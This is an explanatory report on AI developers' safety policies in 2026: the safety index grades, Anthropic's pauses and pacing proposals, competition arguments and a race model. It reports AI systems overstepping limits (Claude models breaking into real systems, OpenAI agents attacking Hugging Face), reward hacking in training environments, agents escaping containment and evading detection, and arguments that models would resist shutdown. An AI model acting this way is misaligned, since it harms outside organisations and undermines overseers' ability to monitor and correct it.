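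The institute's latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, grades companies on "existential safety", meaning their readiness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, and Google DeepMind received a D. Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to The Independent, no company scored above a D in the previous edition.

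The grade was based on each company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The panel judged each company against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged the grades. To assess strategy, the institute looked for official documents, research papers and posts that explained how a company would control such systems. It found no explicit strategy for ensuring control or alignment at any of the nine companies, and none published a numerical estimate of how likely its control or alignment measures were to fail.

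The institute says the top three companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside work, so the D+ overstates how much of a plan they have. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Some of the panel's technical criticism goes too far. One reviewer rejected interpretability as a main safety strategy partly because "detection is not prevention", but detecting a misaligned model does prevent harm if the company then refuses to use it. The criticism is right about companies that have not decided what they would do after detecting such a model.

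The index also has limits as evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades are based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai answered that it had an unpublished internal strategy. Such a strategy might make a company safer than its grade suggests, but outsiders cannot test it.

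The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel broadly agreed or one low grade pulled down the average. The panel includes prominent critics of the companies, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. The institute's summary lists C- as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest in its table is D+.

The index predates OpenAI's September statements and Anthropic's October changes to its Roadmap. OpenAI has since written more plainly about when it would slow down, and Anthropic has retired its main alignment goal without replacing it. Neither company has explained how it would verify the safety of a system more capable than its own staff, so there is little reason to expect the later documents to earn a much better grade.

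## Anthropic's slowdowns of 2026 and the proposal to pace the frontier

Anthropic slowed parts of its work twice in 2026, although it has no published plan for superintelligence and no longer promises to pause. In the summer it stopped some training and testing after its models broke into real computer systems. In the autumn it held back new models and postponed training the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued in two essays that governments should help control the pace of the whole industry.

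### The summer training pause

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems without permission. Testers were measuring the models' hacking ability with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and a misconfigured environment at an outside testing company let the models reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test in which it had deliberately been given internet access.

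Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, attributes the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Fortune (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI also blamed their reinforcement learning environments, where a model can learn to earn rewards by cheating or in other ways its developers never intended.

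Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Mills and Sabin attribute these decisions to the company and name no person or committee.

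Anthropic earlier argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own guardrails. By its own account, its operational security then failed, so it no longer met that condition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, thinks Anthropic paused its riskiest training because of what its models were learning to do from the data. If so, better isolation would contain the problem without fixing it.

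### What Anthropic held back in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several further measures on 30 November, including a six-week delay in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and a release pause with no end date. Some news reports conflated these measures. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to the release of a model.

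| Measure | What Anthropic held back | What continued | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Access to current models | When Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers |
| Limited internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Restricted use and testing | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model, due to start in November | Smaller-scale research | January 2027, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
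| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to help build more capable ones | Research using older models | 14 days after training |

Amodei said that the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Pausing "general" release still allows a developer to give a new model to selected partners, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done before. Rojas (2026) confirms in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers keep the models they already have.

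Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, which was meant to give Anthropic time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on the work planned for those weeks. Anthropic plans to look for vulnerabilities, set up tightly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, clean its training data, and replace some outside software with its own. More than 100 technical staff are moving from the teams that build models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller research projects are continuing, so Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

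Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, a figure Lifland considers slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic could lose a good part of its commercial lead in six weeks while its researchers keep making discoveries with the models they already have.

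### How investors, OpenAI and critics responded

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Karnofsky had expected a company that paused to look alarmist while its competitors attracted more money. Investors did not punish Anthropic this time, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption may also have affected the price.

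OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also published a post the same day. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes their proposal for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Reece observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how far it gets ahead of people. They also mention OpenAI's training pause and its publication of data on how well its models predict text, which Reece thinks they want Anthropic to match.

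Critics mostly found Anthropic's steps too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, and now thinks 85 is more accurate. If, as Häggström supposes, AI would become extremely dangerous after six more generations of Claude, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to at most 84 days.

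Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he thinks the companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be safe, but doesn't say what would change that belief.

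### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes it as a real reversal. Amodei had considered the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone, and studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was now helping to build better AI across the industry, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

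He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

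The case for embedded evaluators is that companies choose what goes into their published reports. Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR found, for example, that the public version of the August Risk Report understated the acceleration. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

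The second essay outlines legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company must accept embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model must not help improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
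5. The government should control the overall pace, either by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research or by blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety improvements.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei does not want to forbid all AI help with AI research, since companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

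He also thinks the government should be able to block training, internal use, and commercial release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with it would not shield companies from lawsuits.

Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as part of a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices put pressure on its rivals. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby pulls others into two races, one towards better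 practices and one towards superintelligence. The first race does not make up for the second if even the best practices are inadequate.

### What a limit on pace would measure

"Pacing" is popular partly because it is vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it means or how it would work, so supporters can claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. The most literal version, a limit on the measured rate of progress, would be very hard to enforce. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's pace.

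A waiting period is easier to check, because checking it requires only the date when training ended and a record of what the model did next. Embedded evaluators could inspect the records, which outsiders would never see. The law would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could make many small improvements that never triggered a wait. It would also have to separate capability research from safety research, though some work, such as cleaning training data, serves both.

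The wait would probably delay superintelligence by less than Amodei wants. In his first essay he argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days, about a third of a year. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms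 the other.

Amodei's fifth principle could work through a cap on computing power or through safety requirements at capability thresholds. He prefers safety requirements because they reward companies for making their models safer. A company that solved its safety problems sooner could proceed sooner. He suggests that Congress empower the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted.

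Lifland favours capping the computing power available for AI research. A regulator could count chips, but it would also have to check which were used for research and which for serving customers. The cap might need to tighten as better algorithms made each chip more useful. Thresholds would be better if regulators could reliably judge whether a model was safe enough. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet do this without contested judgement calls, and the trouble Anthropic and OpenAI had in rating their own models supports his view. For now, a cap or a waiting period would be cruder but easier to enforce.

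Anthropic's policy framework on the pace of research is due by 15 January 2027. According to EconoTimes, the reasoning behind it is that rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough without rules on how fast research proceeds. To go beyond Amodei's essay, the framework would need to specify what regulators should measure and what would make them slow a company down.

### Which steps Anthropic's policy required

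Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not require any of these slowdowns. Its commitments to delay depend on what competitors do, so the July incidents did not trigger them.

The training delay comes closer to having been required, because Anthropic had declared the automated research threshold met three weeks before announcing the delay. But meeting the threshold requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every close competitor has strong protections. Amodei said the companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead doubtful, and he described the measures as voluntary.

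The release pause might have been necessary if the classifiers were too weak against chemical and biological misuse, since Anthropic promises to keep those protections at ASL-3 strength or better. Amodei does not specify the kind of misuse in his explanation. The problem may have been hacking, which Johnson mentions, but the policy has no threshold for it. The embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait also go beyond the policy, and the pace framework is only a goal in the Roadmap.

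Anthropic therefore showed more restraint than it had promised. It had done so before, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), which reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to. OpenAI still had such a rule, but its two-week training pause also followed an incident rather than a formal rating. In 2026, incidents and executives' judgement did more to slow these companies than their published thresholds did.

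With a written commitment, outsiders would still have known what had to happen before work resumed. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have needed specified protections in place. Now it can start training in January if it is satisfied with its own progress. If it does, the public will have no way to tell whether it resumed because security had improved enough or because a rival was catching up.

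The 14-day wait is easier to hold Anthropic to because it specifies a period, a starting point and a forbidden activity. But Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it. Anthropic's January framework would not change that, since it is a policy proposal and would not bind the company.

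## Competition as a reason to keep scaling

The slowdowns of 2026 lasted weeks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered to stop for as long as it might take to learn how to control superintelligence, and the main reason developers give for not stopping is competition. The argument has four steps:

1. If one developer pauses, the others will continue.
2. The pause therefore hands them the lead.
3. A developer careful enough to pause would have led more safely than they will.
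4. So the pause raises the total risk of catastrophe.

The argument draws on two ideas that people often merge. The first is a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all slowed down, but each does worse by slowing down alone. The second is replaceability, which means that if one company refuses to do something, another will do it, so the refusal prevents little harm. A collective action problem gives companies a reason to seek an agreement, but a company that thinks only about replaceability can carry on without one. Replacement is also rarely instant, so if the leading developer stopped, safety researchers could use the time its rivals needed to catch up.

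### Which companies make the argument

Anthropic makes the competition argument most explicitly. In its current policy, the company calls the situation a "collective action problem" and says that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any company could slow down without regulators' help.

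OpenAI accepts the argument only up to a point. Its framework has a competitor clause, and its chief scientist has cited the need to defend against other AI as a reason to move quickly. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he did not say what would count as reckless.

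Mark Zuckerberg rejects the first half of the argument. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports him saying that every developer can already take the time it needs, and that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking rivals to do the same. He does not conclude that the industry should slow down. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places him closer to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. Huang wants those companies to "run as fast as they can".

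In another version of the argument, the rival is China. Dario Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In December, Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

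The competition argument about China concerns how a government might use AI, as well as accidents. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, warns that AI could let a government repress people without human enforcers. As a military example, it says that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first use of a system that autonomously finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

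### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company leads and 15% if a rival leads. The careful company has a 50% chance of leading if it continues and a 20% chance if it pauses.

- If it continues, total risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%.
- If it pauses, total risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%.

Continuing wins by 3 percentage points. The pause costs the company 30 points of its chance of leading, and the rival is 10 points more dangerous, so the difference is 30% of 10. But the calculation assumes that continuing doesn't make anyone less careful. If the extra racing adds more than 3 points to the risk, the company should pause. Small changes to the other inputs matter too:

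| Change to the example | Risk if the company continues | Risk if it pauses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 13% | Continue |
| The rival's risk is 8%, not 15% | 6.5% | 7.4% | Continue, narrowly |
| A short pause still leaves a 45% chance of leading | 10% | 10.5% | Continue, narrowly |
| The pause persuades the rival to cut its risk to 10% | 10% | 9% | Pause |
| Racing adds 4 points to the risk, whoever leads | 14% | 13% | Pause |

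What the careful company learns during its pause reduces the total risk only slightly, because the company would have just a one-in-five chance of leading afterward. If it cut its own risk from 5% to 1%, the total after a pause would fall only from 13% to 12.2%. A pause helps much more if it changes what the rival does.

Nobody can measure these inputs, and every company can choose estimates that favour itself. If two companies each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 15%, both will conclude that they must continue, and at least one of them will be wrong. If the true figure is 10% for both, it makes no difference who leads, and any risk that racing adds has no offsetting benefit. A company that relies on this argument should therefore be able to show outsiders why its own figure is lower.

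### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how racing itself creates risk. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and when µ is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions.

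Unlike a single cooperative project, competing teams may also care who succeeds. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

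- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1, two teams with maximum enmity face a 50% risk, and five such teams face 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk drops to zero. Since every team cuts the same corners, none becomes more likely to win by reducing safety.

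Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowing more usually makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

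When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1, so the leader cuts more corners when a rival is close behind. Risk is usually higher when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but it can be lower if skill matters little and enmity is low. More teams also usually increase the risk, but they sometimes reduce it when each knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against a large field.

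Anyone who wants AI companies to publish more about their progress faces a problem, because rivals can use the same information to judge how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust and reach the agreements that would also lower the risk.

The model only partly supports the competition argument. It explains why a team that is more careful than the others is likely to lose. But its teams all have the same preferences, so it cannot show that a team that cares more about safety than the others should race. In the model, an additional competitor also usually increases the danger, so a company that joins the race to make it safer has to reduce the danger by more than its entry adds.

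Zuckerberg's case against a coordinated slowdown implies that precautions can help developers compete as well as slow them down. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes his view that people won't want agents that are misaligned with them, so developers have a natural incentive to solve the problem. If he is right, a team that skimps on safety loses customers and may lose the race. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less so for a model that hides its aims or one that a company uses only for internal research. Agents can also harm organizations that aren't customers, as in July 2026, when the victim of OpenAI's agents was Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them.

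Anthropic questions another assumption, that the first team to finish settles everything. In its paper on China, it says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and describes the competition as ongoing. A company that falls behind in an ongoing competition can recover, so a pause sets it back less than the model implies. But Anthropic also argues that an advantage in computing power compounds as AI does more of the research. If it compounds fast enough, the competition does have something like a finish line.

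### How far the followers trail

Whether a developer loses its lead by pausing depends on how long it pauses and who is behind it. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's account, so a long pause by one would probably put another in front. Short delays have not had this effect. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, yet in September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described the company as winning the race.

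China is further behind. In May 2026 Anthropic cited estimates that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. The gap in chips is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress how well they work. Still, it is hard to argue from Anthropic's own figures that a six-week delay would give China the lead.

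American developers' lead over Chinese ones might be larger without distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. This explanation does not show how much the lead would grow if distillation stopped.

The more followers depend on distillation, the weaker competition is as a reason to keep scaling. A follower can use distillation to approach the best model it has access to, but needs its own discoveries to go much further. If the leader paused, the follower would catch up and then slow down. Each new release by the leader also gives followers a better model to copy, so racing ahead widens the lead by less than the leader's own progress. The argument that rivals would take the leader's place if it stopped is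 also weaker, because rivals that learn from the leader's models cannot fully replace it.

### Whether the careful company would lead more safely

The strongest evidence of a safety gap concerns Chinese developers. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

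These differences in protection against misuse are weak evidence of who could control a superintelligent system, and the American companies have not shown that they are ready to do so either. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems in 2026, and the two companies shared the top grade for existential safety, a D+, in the Future of Life Institute's index. This evidence suggests that the safety gap between them is small, and in the worked example a small gap means there is little to gain from leading. If no company can yet control superintelligence, the careful company's figure may be far from 5%.

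Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes this point against the China version of the argument. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes so powerful that none of those matter, we should assume that the United States will still control it. Anthropic's example of a hacking model partly answers the first question, because first use of such a system could do real damage, but it does not show that a few months' lead would settle the balance of power.

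Defenders also claim that a careful leader makes other companies safer. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. Days after Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But the companies also had other reasons to act. Governments had pressed them for frameworks at the Seoul summit, and OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face incident. Companies can just as easily copy a retreat, as Williams and Freund feared they would when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

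Amodei concedes in a footnote to his second essay that a company can still set an example when it isn't in front, though less powerfully. So a careful company that fell to second place would lose only some of its influence.

### Conditional pauses

Besides racing or stopping alone, a company can offer to pause if its rivals do. In the worked example, a joint pause would leave the careful company's chance of leading at 50%. If both companies used the time to halve their risks, the total risk would fall from 10% to 5%, much lower than under either option in the original comparison.

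The condition for a pause is hard to set. Karnofsky rejected a rule that would pause Anthropic by default because companies know too little about one another's unreleased models. But a company that offers to pause only once the whole world has verifiably stopped may never have to do so. Amodei's December offer is open to this objection. A company could make a narrower offer, such as a three-month pause if two named American rivals agreed and embedded evaluators confirmed it. Three months is probably shorter than the American lead over China, but other American developers could use the time to catch up, and Zuckerberg has already said that he does not want a coordinated slowdown.

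Competition law is another obstacle to coordination. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, but a company's being free to slow down on its own does not mean it may agree on a speed with its competitors.

### Spending a lead on safety

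A company or country that is ahead can slow down to do safety work, without falling behind, until its lead is nearly gone. The race model's formula for a leader describes this situation. Anthropic's policy includes a duty to slow down in this way when the company has a clear lead.

The American lead may be too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because Anthropic describes that lead in months. His plan therefore needs Chinese cooperation, a longer lead, or followers who slow down when the leaders do. Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Lifland does not think even that would be enough, because he expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown.

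A company with a lead also might not use it to slow down, because the lead would become more valuable as the company got closer to superintelligence. If it did slow down until a rival caught up, they would be level, which is when Anthropic itself expects companies to feel the most pressure to skip precautions.

### Verified agreements

Amodei describes several levels of international agreement. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

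A speed limit on AI would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors would have to know what thousands of chips were computing and how much the algorithms had improved. METR found that improvement hard to estimate even at a company that had invited it in. Within democracies, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A limit covering China and the United States would require both to accept something equally intrusive.

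China also has reasons to distrust the offer. In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the state-run Global Times attributed the American executives' calls for a slowdown to a wish to keep their market dominance. The accusation is self-interested, but Anthropic does ask China to cooperate on safety while lobbying to keep China from getting advanced chips. The company believes talks would go best if the United States had a large lead. Lifland would instead pause American research first, partly to convince China that the United States was serious. Anthropic and Lifland disagree about whether pressure or reassurance would make the Chinese government more willing to bargain.

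### Lobbying for binding rules

A law that binds every American developer would remove the domestic collective action problem, because no company would fall behind its American rivals by obeying. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to be able to block dangerous models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also meet a size test, such as more than $500 million in AI business.

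Critics suspect large companies of wanting rules that protect their position. Exempting small developers weakens this criticism, but a growing rival would still face the rules just as it became a threat. David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

American law would not bind Chinese developers, and it may come too late if the shorter forecasts for automated AI research are right. Lobbying also requires little sacrifice, since a company can keep doing what its proposed limit would forbid. Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge by adopting embedded evaluators and a 14-day waiting period before any law requires them, but it recommends a wait at least four times as long for the whole industry.

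## Whether scaling can be justified without a plan

Suppose only one company could build frontier AI. Competition would give it no reason to hurry, but it might still want to keep scaling before it knew how to control a superintelligent system, because safety researchers may need stronger models to study and sick people are waiting for cures. Real developers give these reasons too, and at least one of them has no finished plan, even an unpublished one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

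### Why there may be no second attempt

Engineers usually make dangerous machines safer by studying failures. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer fixes its other planes. But if a misaligned superintelligent system took control, people might never regain it, and nobody could apply the lesson. Developers would therefore need a method that worked the first time, and good evidence for it before they built the system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, expects that without more robust alignment, people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence.

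Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Nobody writes a model's aims into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well, and many different aims could produce that behaviour. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people now consume sweeteners that supply none. A model could likewise end up with aims that fitted its training but lead it to act in unexpected ways once it has more power. They argue that almost any aims would give it a reason to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off, and that a superintelligent system would succeed. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

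Their near-certainty also depends on the claims that methods which work on weaker systems will almost always fail on superintelligent ones, and that no partial failure will leave people a second chance. Nobody can test either claim directly. The incidents of 2026 give some support to the earlier steps. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. But people discovered what the agents had done and tightened their controls, so the incidents are better evidence that training produces unwanted aims than that people will be unable to recover from a first failure.

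A more modest argument does not depend on confidence that disaster is coming. If a failure might be irreversible and a developer cannot yet tell whether its method works, it should decide in advance what would make it stop, and it must be able to do so. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to commit firmly to being physically able to pause or restrict its models. Keeping that ability may be difficult once a model writes most of a company's code and runs its monitoring.

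Someone who thinks the risk is 1% can accept this argument as easily as someone who thinks it is 90%. The argument would also allow a company to keep scaling until the stopping rule applied.

### What developers can learn from weaker systems

Defenders of scaling reply that nobody can work out how to control advanced AI without studying it. This argument has considerable merit. OpenAI found weaknesses in its training environment by letting capable models attack it, and Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment. He also expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

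This justifies scaling all the way to superintelligence only if lessons from each generation of models carry over to the next. The evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra avoided the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack but was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. A developer could fix one generation's known faults and still miss new ones in the next generation if that generation is better at hiding them.

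The reply also justifies less scaling than its defenders sometimes suggest. It supports building a somewhat stronger model and studying it, but not starting on the next model before the study is finished. When AI does much of the research, the study may take longer than building the next model.

A related objection is that a detailed plan written today would probably be wrong. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it came to find its early specifications too rigid. But uncertainty about methods is a poor reason to leave a stopping rule unspecified. Mountain climbers often agree on a turnaround time before they set out, even though they can't predict the weather or their own condition, because they expect to judge badly near the summit. An AI company could revise its rule as it learned more, provided that it explained the change and made it before the rule applied.

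### Whether there will be time to correct course

If capabilities grow gradually, dangerous behaviour should appear first in systems too weak to do lasting harm. Developers could then correct it at each stage, and might never face a first attempt that had to succeed. To some extent this happened in 2026. Models broke into real systems, people noticed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections.

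The same incidents show that people can miss warnings. OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and recognised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic had no incident as severe, but Benton thinks this was partly luck (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

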